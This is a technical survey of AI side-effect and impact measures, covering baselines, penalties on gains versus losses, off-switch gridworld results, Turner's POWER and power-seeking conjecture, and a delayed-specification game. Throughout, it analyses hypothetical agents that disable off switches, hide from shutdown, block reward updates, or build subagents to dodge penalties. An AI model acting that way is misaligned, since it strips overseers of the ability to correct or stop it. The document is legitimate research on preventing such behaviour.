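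Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on the task. An agent that opened the door only to get to the store should close it again, but an agent whose task was to save the vase on the belt should leave it intact. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo either effect, and the never-acted baseline gives it a reason to undo both.

Krakovna and colleagues leave this distinction to the task reward. The designer gives a reward of 1 for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back. They think this is reasonable to ask of a designer because it is part of specifying what the agent should do, whereas side effects concern everything it shouldn't do.

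Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from offsetting may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects that come with the rewarded states. Some tasks have no clear moment of completion and give reward along the way. And an agent that goes on earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, because continuing reward creates an incentive that a one-time reward wouldn't.

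Krakovna's post suggests that designers who can't change the reward in this way restart the never-acted baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. This handles both examples. The agent earns its reward for the vase by lifting it off, so from then on the comparison is with a world in which the vase is safe. It earns its shopping reward only at the store, so until then the comparison is with the closed house. The designer would still need a rollout at each restart to catch delayed damage. Rewards also have to be rare, because an agent that earned one at every step would restart its baseline at every step, which is the same as using the stepwise baseline.

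Two other proposals lie between the baselines. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did long ago, which other people may have come to rely on. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would not undo the consequences of reaching its goal, but could offset its other effects. This matches the distinction between the door and the rescued vase, but someone has to supply the graph, and the method works only for tasks with a definite goal.

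### When doing nothing means a crash

All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would crash the car. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the measure penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can do, it also penalizes steering, because steering leaves the agent able to do far more than a crash would.

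The never-acted baseline isn't always better. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, never acting also means crashing. They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. In the future-task paper, by contrast, the baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe.

A baseline of following the road would solve the problem for this car, but such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead defines a separate default for each action. Each default serves the same intent as the action while committing the agent to as little as possible. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed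 change. A contract fixes these pairs in advance, so an operator can't pick whichever default makes an action look harmless. The approach suits office software, where many actions have a provisional version, but it requires someone to write the list of defaults.

Marklund and colleagues model the agent's absence with a separate set of transition probabilities, for an environment where nobody has deployed it, rather than as one of the agent's actions. On the winding road, this would presumably mean that a person is driving. They use the comparison with this environment to judge how well an agent has done, not to compute a penalty. An agent that used the comparison to compute a penalty would have to predict what people would do in its absence.

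An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), uses another reference value, the best that a policy can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A neural network with random initial settings is one such policy. These policies perform poorly, but their lack of information usually keeps them from doing anything terrible. Driving is an exception, because a car needs skilled control just to stay on the road.

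### Causal responsibility as a second principle

Krakovna and colleagues defend the baseline by arguing that the agent doesn't cause the default outcomes. This defence doesn't follow from the value of options. If it is right, the foundation of the three measures has two parts, that losing options is bad and that an agent is responsible only for the losses it causes.

The second part is substantive, as a medical example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive, but half of those killed by the second would have lived without it. The second treatment therefore harms 10 per cent of patients, while the first harms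 nobody. *Counterfactual harm* defines harm as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, counting gains as zero. This has the same form as a deviation measure that counts only losses, except that it uses the person's utility instead of the agent's options.

The example also counts against one proposal for choosing a baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, an idea they credit to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. This would help in chaotic environments, where any action changes countless details and an agent with an ordinary baseline may do almost nothing. But comparing survival probabilities would give the two treatments the same score. And if a clumsy visitor had a one-in-ten chance of breaking a vase, an agent could stop the visitor and then break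 the vase itself with the same probability, without penalty.

Causal responsibility doesn't supply the default, however. Richens and colleagues compare a medicine with a placebo, but they think a doctor's negligence calls for a comparison with standard clinical practice. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an outcome counts as harm only if its utility falls below a default level, which also has to come from outside the definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm an agent expects to cause against a baseline decision. The choice matters on the winding road, where most people would say that a driver who lets go of the wheel has caused the crash, because they compare the driver with someone driving normally.

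The principle also leaves open whether to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, or if it had skipped only its last action. Suppose the agent has rescued the vase and then puts it back on the belt. By the first comparison, the agent has caused no loss, because the vase would have broken anyway. By the second, the agent has broken the vase, which would have survived without that last action. The second seems right here, but the first works better with the open door, because the agent exposed the vase to the wind. Causal responsibility therefore rules out the starting-state baseline, which blames the agent for what other people do, but it doesn't settle which of the other two to use.

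## Penalising lost options or every change in ability

After choosing a baseline, a designer has to choose a summary function, which determines whether the agent is penalised for becoming more able than it would have been by default. The truncated version, max(V(s′) − V(s), 0), counts only losses, while the absolute version, |V(s′) − V(s)|, also counts gains. If an agent could collect 10 from some reward function by default and an action raises this to 13, the truncated penalty is 0 and the absolute penalty is 3.

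In their standard forms, relative reachability and the future-task reward with a reference agent ignore gains in ability, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises them. Penalising gains is odd for a method meant to keep options open. Turner and colleagues concede that the choice "seems confusing" at first, because nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal.

### Why a gain can be a bad sign

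Their reason comes from the repeated game in which designers correct the agent's reward. A correction works only if the agent can still pursue the right goal and the designers can still make the correction. Suppose an agent predicts that the designers will switch it off unless it acts. It would earn no task reward while off, so it has a reason to escape, perhaps by hiding in the factory. An agent in hiding can do much more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone comes to zero, even though the designers can no longer fix the reward.

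Turner's 2018 forum post introducing the method gives a small example. An agent can stand in any of three squares and has one auxiliary goal for each. It is 95 per cent sure that a person is about to switch it off. Its expected value for each goal is 0.05 if it does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch, an average change of 0.95. This early version of the penalty divides that change by the impact of a small reference action, here 0.5, which gives 1.9. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The penalty for switching itself off would be 0.1. A truncated penalty, which counts only decreases, would still be 0.1 for switching itself off but zero for disabling the switch.

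The penalty for disabling the switch shrinks if shutdown is unlikely. At a shutdown probability of 0.1 per cent, it is only 0.002. But the agent then expects to gain at most 0.001 of task reward from disabling the switch, so the penalty is still at least twice the expected gain.

### The off-switch tests

Turner and colleagues tested the argument in a gridworld called Correction. The episode ends after two time steps, too soon for the agent to reach the goal, unless the agent disables an off switch. Scoring works as in their other gridworlds, with disabling the switch as the side effect, so the best possible score is 0, which the agent gets by letting the shutdown happen. Krakovna and colleagues later ran the same gridworld with their own implementation. A dash in the table marks a combination that the researchers did not report.

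| Penalty | Baseline | Gains counted | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | Stepwise | Yes | Pass | – |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise | No | Fail | – |
| Attainable utility | Never acted | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Never acted | No | – | Fail |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Never acted | Yes | – | Pass |
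| Relative reachability | Never acted | No | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability | Never acted | Not applicable | – | Pass |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because those agents differ only in the summary function. The never-acted rows show the same result for both attainable utility and relative reachability. So relative reachability failed because it counts only losses, not because it is based on states, and it passes once it also counts gains.

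Counting gains isn't enough to protect the switch, though. An attainable utility agent without a rollout still disabled it at every β up to 1. The two teams also got opposite results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents spared the switch because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it, presumably because the agent could do almost everything at the start, so staying on barely changed its abilities.

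Unreachability passes for a different reason, probably because the agent is off in the baseline state and can't return to that state after disabling its switch. If so, a measure that counts only losses can also protect an off switch, provided it gives enough weight to the option of being off.

All of this evidence comes from one small gridworld where shutdown ends the episode. Krakovna and colleagues note that the difference between the two summary functions does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They also couldn't test the stepwise baseline, because their rollouts assumed a deterministic environment and this one isn't.

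### What the absolute version costs

A penalty on every change in ability also penalises useful gains. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this absolute version hinders desirable change more than the truncated version, which penalises only losses. For example, in their test with the vase on the belt, using undiscounted relative reachability and the never-acted baseline, the agent put the rescued vase back only when the penalty counted gains.

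In a comment on Turner's post, Krakovna pointed out that the off switch is ambiguous. It could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle in the environment, which the agent should disable. The agent can't tell which it is from the gridworld, and the absolute penalty discourages disabling it in both cases.

Rohin Shah doubted that such an agent could do anything useful. Many helpful actions may make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, which changes its ability to do everything else. Shah added that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet nearly every requirement Turner had listed for a good impact measure, so he thought the list should also require the agent to do something.

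Turner answers that the penalty discourages actions without forbidding them. When a reader asked whether an agent told to invent a better solar cell could first study a materials science textbook, he replied that it depends on how much power the agent would gain by doing so, compared with other plans. He accepts that the method holds back a well-meaning agent as much as a dangerous one.

### POWER

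"Power" has an exact meaning here. Turner defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and on AXRP he cited the French *pouvoir*, which means both "power" and "to be able to". The formal version, written in capitals, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_r(s) − r(s)]

where the average is over a distribution of reward functions r. The formula leaves out r(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer do anything about it. The factor in front rescales the total, so that POWER runs from 0 to 1 if the rewards do.

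A small example shows how POWER relates to the two kinds of penalty. Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of four rooms and stay there. If it does nothing, someone will soon switch it off for good. If it disables the switch, it can still reach the four rooms but can never be off. Each reward function gives a random value between 0 and 1 to each room and to being off.

An agent that is off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random value. An agent that has disabled the switch has a POWER of 4/5, the average of the best of four. But for one reward function in five, being off is worth more than any of the rooms, so disabling the switch is a loss. Averaged over all reward functions, the gains come to 1/3 and the losses to 1/30:

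- The change in POWER is gains minus losses, or 0.30.
- The absolute penalty is gains plus losses, or about 0.37.
- The truncated penalty is the losses alone, or about 0.03.

The truncated penalty isn't quite zero here because some reward functions assign more reward to being off. In Correction, no auxiliary reward function gave any reward after shutdown, so nothing offset the gain from staying on.

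The aims conflict. An agent that maximises its options, measured by how well it could do on average at a later goal drawn at random, disables the switch to gain 0.30. The future-task bonus without a reference agent is an average of this kind over goal states, so it rewards the agent for gaining power. The absolute penalty counts gains as well as losses. The net change in POWER can't exceed their sum, so an agent that keeps this penalty small also keeps its POWER nearly steady. Relative reachability and the repaired future-task reward neither reward nor penalise the gain.

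"Preserving options" can mean keeping the options one has or collecting as many as possible, so the phrase obscures this difference. The ambiguity came up on AXRP when Turner suggested that, in simple gridworlds, the default policy could be the one that maximises power. Such a policy would go around the box rather than push it into a corner. Daniel Filan replied that in the real world this policy would accumulate resources, which hardly counts as inaction. Turner agreed and thought that maintaining one's power was probably the better default.

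### From preserving options to limiting power

Turner's early work contains both ideas. The 2019 paper is mostly about staying able to pursue the correct goal, but Turner's 2018 post had already suggested that the penalty would work for advanced agents because power is a "common utility achievement currency". On that theory, the designer's choice of auxiliary goals matters little, since more power helps with nearly all of them.

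Turner made power the main subject of *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts he finished in 2020 under the name TurnTrout. The sequence starts from the idea that people feel an impact when something changes their ability to get what they want. It then proposes the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which is that when an agent has the wrong goal and its best plan is catastrophic, this is usually because the plan involves gaining power. If the conjecture is true, an agent with no incentive to gain power would have little reason to cause a catastrophe, even if its designers had no idea how to describe what people value.

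This led Turner to change the formula. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, which is a fair proxy for power. A very capable agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing survival and then limits it. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while its ability to do its task increased greatly. Turner therefore dropped the separate auxiliary functions and used the task reward, r, in their place, so that any improvement in the agent's ability to do its task counts towards the penalty.

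He also stopped counting losses. The final penalty in the sequence is

β · max(V_r(next state after a) − V_r(next state after ∅), 0) / (V_r(s) − Q_r(s, ∅))

The numerator is the expected gain in the agent's future ability to do its own task, compared with doing nothing for a step. The denominator is the value the agent gives up by idling for that step instead of acting optimally. Turner dropped losses of ability from the penalty because many cautious plans leave the agent less able to maximise r, and he didn't want to discourage them. In Correction, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when β was 0.125 or less.

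In the value-difference form, the 2020 penalty is the reverse of relative reachability, because it covers only the agent's own goal and counts only gains. An agent with this penalty could smash every vase in the building without being penalised if vases had nothing to do with its task, while relative reachability would let an agent take over the building without penalty as long as no state became harder for it to reach.

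At the end of the sequence, Turner gave his credences:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| If it is true, an agent that really didn't gain power would not cause a catastrophe | 85% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own goal beats penalising gains in other goals | 65% |
| Some version of the method solves side effects for less-than-human agents on a very wide range of real tasks | 65% |
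| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

Multiplying the first two gives about 60 per cent for the idea of limiting power, compared with 25 per cent for a simple formula that avoids catastrophe. Side effects have a separate row, so by 2020 Turner treated them as a different problem from catastrophe.

The doubts about a formula were reasonable. Turner records an objection from Stuart Armstrong that an agent could build a second agent to pursue the task while restricting its own future actions. The first agent's measured ability would stay low, and the penalty would vanish. By the 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop power-seeking by giving an agent something to maximise. He has since added a warning that the work treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception.

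### Two readings of the absolute penalty

Do these changes mean that attainable utility preservation has a different aim from the other two measures? One can argue it either way.

On the *correction reading*, the aim is still to preserve an option, which is the designers' ability to give the agent a better goal. This is the reason Turner and colleagues give. The regret bound in Turner's dissertation, 1 − γ^(t+k), fits this reading well. Irreversible damage makes the return time k infinite, and escaping correction makes the correction time t infinite. In both cases the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. A designer who cares about the corrected goal therefore needs to discourage both, and penalising losses and gains together is a crude way to do it. Turner argued similarly on AXRP that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit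 to how much they can lose.

On the *power reading*, limiting what the agent can do is an aim in itself, because power in the wrong hands is dangerous whether or not anyone is about to make a correction. Turner said in the same interview that, with a very capable agent, he would worry about power more than about vases. The 2020 penalty strongly supports this reading. It ignores losses, so it doesn't preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal, or any goal. Like relative reachability, it still compares the values attainable after an action with those attainable after a default. But if the method had always aimed to preserve options, dropping the penalty on losses would have removed its main part.

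The power reading seems right for the 2020 version. The 2019 version is harder to classify because its stated purpose is correction, while its formula measures only ability. Correction and ability usually go together when somebody is about to press an off switch, which is the only situation the gridworlds test.

### Cases that would separate the readings

Other situations also separate correction from ability. The next table follows from the definitions, assuming that the penalty covers effects far enough ahead and that the agent can do nothing once it is off or destroyed. The experiments described here did not test the last two cases.

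| What the agent does | Its ability, compared with the default | Designers' ability to correct it | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the off switch just before shutdown | Much higher | Lost | None | Large |
| Stops a flood that would have destroyed it | Much higher | Kept | None | Large |
| Blocks an update to its reward function | Unchanged | Lost | None | None |

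The last case follows from the definition of V_r(s), which is the most the agent could collect if it pursued r from then on, regardless of what it will actually pursue. That value doesn't change if designers rewrite the agent's reward and leave it running. An agent that blocks the rewrite therefore gains no ability and incurs no penalty, even though it has prevented the kind of correction that the 2019 paper describes.

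On the correction reading, the penalty should apply to disabling the switch and blocking the update, but not to stopping the flood. On the power reading, it should apply to disabling the switch and stopping the flood. The absolute penalty matches the power reading in all three cases. Turner's assessment on AXRP is consistent with this. He said the method can help people keep the ability to switch an agent off, but does little against manipulation unless the manipulation is a means of gaining power. He advised against calling a capable agent of this kind *corrigible*, the usual term for an agent that accepts correction.

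The correction reading could still hold approximately. This would need evidence that, in realistic environments, large gains in an agent's ability usually reduce people's ability to correct it, and that agents seldom escape correction without such a gain. An experiment could test this by putting switches, floods and reward updates in the same world and recording how often the penalty applied to the wrong thing.

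A proof would be stronger evidence, but each reading needs a different one. The power reading needs a proof of some version of the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which doesn't involve correction. For the correction reading, the proof would have to show that when designers don't yet know the right goal, the best agent for them avoids gains in ability as well as losses. It can't assume that the correction will arrive at a fixed time whatever the agent does, because extra ability could then only help the agent with its corrected goal, and there would be no reason to penalise a gain.

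## A common derivation from uncertainty about later goals

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) comes closest to proving the correction reading. It describes an agent that must act before it learns the right goal, and derives exactly how the agent should behave. The result justifies part of what the three measures have in common. But it doesn't justify the penalty on gains, because in the model the correction arrives whatever the agent does.

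### The delayed specification game

The game has two players, a human and an AI assistant. Both see the state of the environment at every step, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the reward functions that might be true. The human does nothing until a random step, then announces the true function in full. The announcement doesn't change the environment, and the assistant can't affect when it happens.

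The assistant's score is the total discounted true reward from the first step on, including the steps before it learned what the reward was. After the announcement, it should follow the best policy for the announced reward function. The remaining problem is to choose its policy for the period before the announcement, which Turner and colleagues call the *prefix policy*. One of their examples is an Uber driver without a customer, who might wait close to many likely customers.

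This is a special kind of *assistance game*, in which an AI system tries to maximise a reward that only the human can observe. It is also a simpler version of the repeated game in the 2019 paper on attainable utility, because the designer makes one correction instead of many, which is complete and always right.

### Value before and after the announcement

Suppose the announcement comes at step t and the true reward function is r. The assistant collects r(s_i) at each earlier step i and does as well as possible from then on. Its total is

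Σ γ^i r(s_i) + γ^t V_r(s_t)

where the sum runs over the steps before t. The assistant doesn't know r during those steps, so its behaviour can't depend on which function is true. Averaging over the prior therefore just replaces each reward and each best attainable value with its mean:

Σ γ^i E[r(s_i)] + γ^t E[V_r(s_t)]

By the definition of POWER, the mean best attainable value at a state is the mean reward there plus γ/(1 − γ) times the state's POWER. Substituting this and multiplying everything by 1 − γ gives

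(1 − γ) Σ γ^i E[r(s_i)] + γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)

where the sum now includes step t. Averaged over the possible times t and the states the assistant might be in, this is Theorem 2.7 of the paper. The first term is the reward the assistant expects while it is still guessing. The second is its ability to pursue whatever goal the human announces.

A small example, which isn't from the paper, shows how the two terms can conflict. The assistant starts in a hallway with three one-way doors, each leading to a different room. The first room gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. One of the other two gives 1 and the other gives 0, but the assistant has no idea which is which. The first room therefore has a mean reward and a POWER of 0.6. The hallway has a mean reward of 0 but a POWER of 1, because an assistant that hears the announcement there can go straight to the best room.

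With γ at 0.9, entering the first room immediately is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Waiting in the hallway for an announcement at step t is worth 0.9^(t+1), which is 0.59 when t is 4 and 0.53 when t is 5. The assistant should keep its options open by waiting if it expects the announcement within four steps, and otherwise enter the first room immediately.

If either POWER or mean reward is the same in every state, only the other matters. Mean reward is the same in every state whenever the prior gives each state an independent random reward from the same distribution, which is how the 2019 experiments generated their auxiliary rewards. An assistant with that prior has no reason to do anything except stay as capable as possible until it hears from the human.

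### A constant chance of learning the goal

The formula becomes more practical if the announcement has the same probability, p, at every step. Turner and colleagues justify this choice with a principle from information theory. If designers know only the average time they will take to correct the agent, a constant probability assumes the least beyond that average. Designers who expect to take 20 steps on average would set p to 1/20.

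The assistant is still waiting after step i with probability (1 − p)^i, and the announcement comes at exactly step i with probability (1 − p)^(i−1) · p. From step 1 on, each step therefore contributes

γ^i (1 − p)^i E[r(s_i)] + γ^i (1 − p)^(i−1) p E[V_r(s_i)]

to the expected total. Multiplying by 1 − p, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies, turns this into

((1 − p)γ)^i · ((1 − p) E[r(s_i)] + p E[V_r(s_i)])

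This is the discounted reward of an ordinary Markov decision process. So the best prefix policy is the one that maximises

(1 − p) · mean reward + p · mean best attainable value

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This is Theorem 2.9. Step 0 makes no difference, since every policy starts in the same state.

The theorem saves a great deal of computation, because problems with hidden information are very hard to solve in general, whereas ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved efficiently. The theorem also means the assistant doesn't have to keep track of time, because its expected wait is always the same.

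The mean best attainable value is 9 in the hallway and 6 in the first room. The derived reward is 9p for a step in the hallway and 0.6 + 5.4p for a step in the room. The assistant should wait if p is above 1/6, which means it expects to wait fewer than six steps.

### The future-task bonus as an approximate special case

Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had made the same timing assumption by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at each step. Turner and colleagues describe that work as, "to an approximation", a special case of Theorem 2.9. This case uses a uniform prior over reward functions that each give a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The mean best attainable value is then an average over goal states, as in the future-task bonus. One difference is that these functions give a reward at every step the agent stays at its goal, while a future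 task gives a reward only once, on arrival.

The discounting also differs. In the game, a later step counts for less because reward is discounted and because the announcement may already have come. With γ at 0.9 and p at 0.1, the combined factor is 0.81. The future-task reward uses a single factor of 0.9 for both purposes, so it doesn't penalise a later task for starting late.

The weights are also set differently. In the game, p determines the weight on attainable value relative to the mean reward, which is p/(1 − p), or 1/9 when p is 0.1. The future-task reward would have this weight if β were 1.11, but Krakovna and colleagues tuned β to the current task.

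The largest gap concerns the current task. If the prior is uniform over single-state goals, every state has the same mean reward, so the assistant has no reason in the game to do any particular task before the announcement. The future-task reward and the attainable utility penalty both take the task from outside the prior. The first adds the task's own reward. In the second, the random auxiliary rewards average 1/2 in every state, so Turner and colleagues have to use the task reward in place of the designer's average guess.

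The game requires both terms to come from the same prior. Designers who choose a task reward and a set of auxiliary rewards separately don't meet that condition. The two-task account from 2020 justifies their practice better because it treats the later task as a different task. The game is the better model when the agent's present reward is an imperfect attempt at the true one.

### Why the baseline drops out

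Theorem 2.9 covers the plain future-task bonus, without the reference agent. Turner and colleagues do bring in a baseline in Proposition 3.3, which gives another reward function with the same best policies:

E[r(s_i)] − p/(1 − p) · (E[V_r(s′_i)] − E[V_r(s_i)])

Here s′_i is the state that some baseline policy, run from the start, would have reached by step i. The formula looks much like the penalty recipe, since it takes the expected reward and subtracts a weighted loss of attainable value relative to a baseline in which the agent never acted.

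The weight, p/(1 − p), is the odds that the assistant learns the goal at any given step. If correction becomes very unlikely, the weight falls to zero and the assistant just maximises its mean reward. Turner's dissertation mistakenly has the weight growing to infinity as p falls to zero, and the final paper omits this remark.

The baseline term, however, doesn't change the ranking of policies. The baseline policy runs separately from the same starting point, so the assistant can't influence s′_i, and the term subtracts the same total from every policy. The proposition therefore holds for any baseline policy, even a destructive one.

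In the conveyor belt example, suppose the agent can either leave the dish, which a person then eats, or keep intervening so that it stays uneaten. The states "uneaten" and "eaten" each have a random reward between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the mean best attainable value is 6.5 while the dish is uneaten and 5 once the person has eaten it. With p at 0.1, the rewards per step after the first are as follows.

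| Baseline policy | Agent saves the dish | Agent lets the person eat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| Let the person eat | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Save the dish | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The agent takes the dish in every row, so the derived objective rewards interference. Comparing the agent with a default course of action doesn't help if the formula just subtracts one average from another.

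The cancellation depends on the baseline running from the start, so the proposition doesn't apply to a stepwise baseline, which the agent can influence. The original attainable utility penalty used a stepwise baseline and an absolute value that the proposition lacks, so it resembles the derived formula less than it first appears to.

### Grading attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also used the game to evaluate the attainable utility penalty in two of the 2019 gridworlds, Options and Damage. One agent learned with the penalty, using 20 random auxiliary reward functions. The other followed the best policy for the task reward alone. After 10 steps, the researchers calculated how much reward each agent could still earn if told the true goal, and added the reward it had already earned under that goal before learning it.

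They did this for 1,000 random goals and two hand-written ones. Neither agent had seen any of these goals before. The first hand-written goal is the hidden score from 2019, which deducts points for the side effect. The second is its exact opposite, so it rewards the agent for causing the side effect. The table shows the attainable utility agent's score minus the other agent's score.

| Later goal | Options | Damage |
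|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which the attainable utility agent scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Random goals, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random goals, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the target without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The opposite goal | −2 | −20 |

With γ at 0.996, a goal that gives a reward of at most 1 per step has a maximum total discounted reward of about 250. The mean advantage in Options is therefore modest, at about 6 per cent of the maximum, but fairly consistent. In Damage, the attainable utility agent won slightly less than half the time, and its mean advantage was small but positive because it did much better on a few goals. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two worlds differ.

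The large advantages on the first hand-written goal are unsurprising, as they note, because attainable utility preservation was designed to pass these tests. The results on the opposite goal are more informative. An agent that has avoided the side effect can still cause it after the announcement, so it loses only what it missed in the first 10 steps. On the first goal, the agent that had already caused the side effect couldn't undo it.

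The experiment supports the idea that the score measures something like side effects. It is weaker evidence that the attainable utility penalty solves the game, because it compares the penalty with an agent that ignores side effects. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on the reward in Theorem 2.9, which would have shown how close the penalty comes to the best possible score.

### Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility

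Economists had derived a sum of best values in a different way four decades earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who first chooses a *menu*, which is a set of items, and later picks one item from it. Kreps assumed nothing about why the person might want a larger menu. The theorem starts from how the person ranks the menus and derives the uncertainty about later tastes from that ranking.

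The ranking has to cover every pair of menus and be free of cycles. It also has to satisfy two axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. This is *preference for flexibility*.
- If adding some items to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes no difference after other items have joined the menu.

Kreps proved that, for a finite set of items, a ranking has these properties exactly when it fits a formula of the type

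v(menu) = Σ max u(item, taste)

Each term in the sum is the value of the best item on the menu under one of a finite list of possible later tastes. The person ranks menus *as if* they were unsure which taste they will have later but sure to choose the best item once they know.

Suppose a cupboard may hold a vase, a jug and a bowl. Tomorrow its owner will take out one of them, either for flowers or for soup.

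| Item | Value for flowers | Value for soup |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | 4 | 0 |
| Jug | 3 | 1 |
| Bowl | 0 | 3 |

The vase alone is worth 4 and the bowl alone 3, but together they are worth 4 + 3 = 7. With a single known taste, a menu could never be worth more than its best item. Adding the jug to the vase raises the total from 4 to 5. Adding it to the vase and the bowl leaves the total at 7, because for each purpose one of them is better than the jug. By the second axiom, the jug will add nothing to any larger menu that includes both.

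For impact measures, a state of the environment is like a menu. The items are the futures still open to the agent, the tastes are the goals it might later have, and V_r(s) is the value of the best future for goal r. The mean best attainable value in Theorem 2.9 and the plain future-task bonus are both sums of this kind.

This route helps explain why a designer should think in terms of a list of later goals, a question the game leaves open. Someone who worries about unforeseen side effects can't write such a list. Nehring (1999) treats a preference for larger menus as a possible sign that people expect contingencies they can't yet describe. But designers who rank states as the axioms require are already acting as if they had a list.

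But Kreps's theorem doesn't identify which later tastes are possible. Doubling the probability of wanting flowers and halving the value of every item under that taste gives the same total, so a ranking of menus can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) enriches the set of menus to obtain uniqueness results that Kreps's model lacks. In such a model, the number of tastes can serve as a measure of how uncertain a person is about the future, according to the survey *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012).

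*Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) lets the menu depend on an observable state of the world. It takes the probabilities of these states as given and has a separate term for the belief that each taste will occur in each state. Applying this to an impact measure would mean learning F, the distribution of future tasks, from how people's wish for flexibility varies with their circumstances. Designers would still have to choose F, but they would have some evidence about it.

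### Are more options ever worse?

The first axiom can serve as a test of impact measures, although none of the papers on the three measures uses it this way. Suppose one state leaves open every option that another does, and at least one more. A measure passes if, with the baseline held fixed, it never gives the state with more options a worse score.

The cupboard can represent the environment. Suppose it would hold the vase and the jug by default, so the best values are 4 for flowers and 1 for soup.

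| What the cupboard holds | Sum of best values | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase and jug (the default) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Jug and bowl | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Vase, jug and bowl | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The sum of best values always passes. One weakness is that breaking the vase but bringing in a bowl scores 6, which is better than the default. The losses-only penalty, which relative reachability and the repaired future-task reward use, also passes, because adding an item never raises it. The penalty for losses and gains fails, because an agent that puts a bowl next to the vase and the jug receives a penalty of 2, twice the penalty for losing the jug.

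The losses-only penalty has a closer connection to Kreps than this. It gives an agent credit for each goal only up to the default level, and capping the value of the best item is the same as capping every item's value and then taking the best. The total credit is therefore a sum of best values, for tastes that are fully satisfied at the default level. In the cupboard example, the owner would have to find the bowl no better for soup than the jug. Both axioms therefore allow truncation, but they give no reason to expect such tastes. It would be odd if whatever an inactive agent would have left people happened to satisfy their future wants completely.

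Failing the test isn't always a fault. Dekel and colleagues allow for a preference for *commitment*, meaning that a person sometimes prefers a smaller menu. Someone on a diet might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, and a designer might likewise prefer an agent that can't do certain things. The absolute penalty mixes the two preferences. For a single goal, with attainable value V and a default value of c,

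−|V − c| = 2 · min(V, c) − V − c

The term min(V, c) is the capped credit, which rewards the agent for keeping its options, up to the default level. The term −V penalises it for having any options. The last term depends only on the baseline. Averaged over goals, V is the mean best attainable value, which Theorem 2.9 adds as a bonus and attainable utility preservation subtracts.

### What the derivation supplies and what designers add

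The sum of best values has the strongest support. It follows from uncertainty about the true reward in the delayed specification game, and from two axioms about choice that don't involve probability in Kreps's theorem. All three measures build on the best attainable values for a range of goals, so they do share this part of a foundation. The game also gives a value for β, but only when the chance of correction is constant and the task reward is a fair average of the possible true rewards.

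Neither argument implies a baseline. In the game the baseline cancels out, and Kreps's model has none. A baseline affects behaviour only after a designer truncates the difference for each goal or takes its absolute value. In the example with the dish, an agent that lets the person eat receives 0.50 per step when that is the default. If the penalty counts only losses, an agent that saves the dish receives 0.48, so it no longer gains by interfering. If the penalty also counts gains, it receives 0.30.

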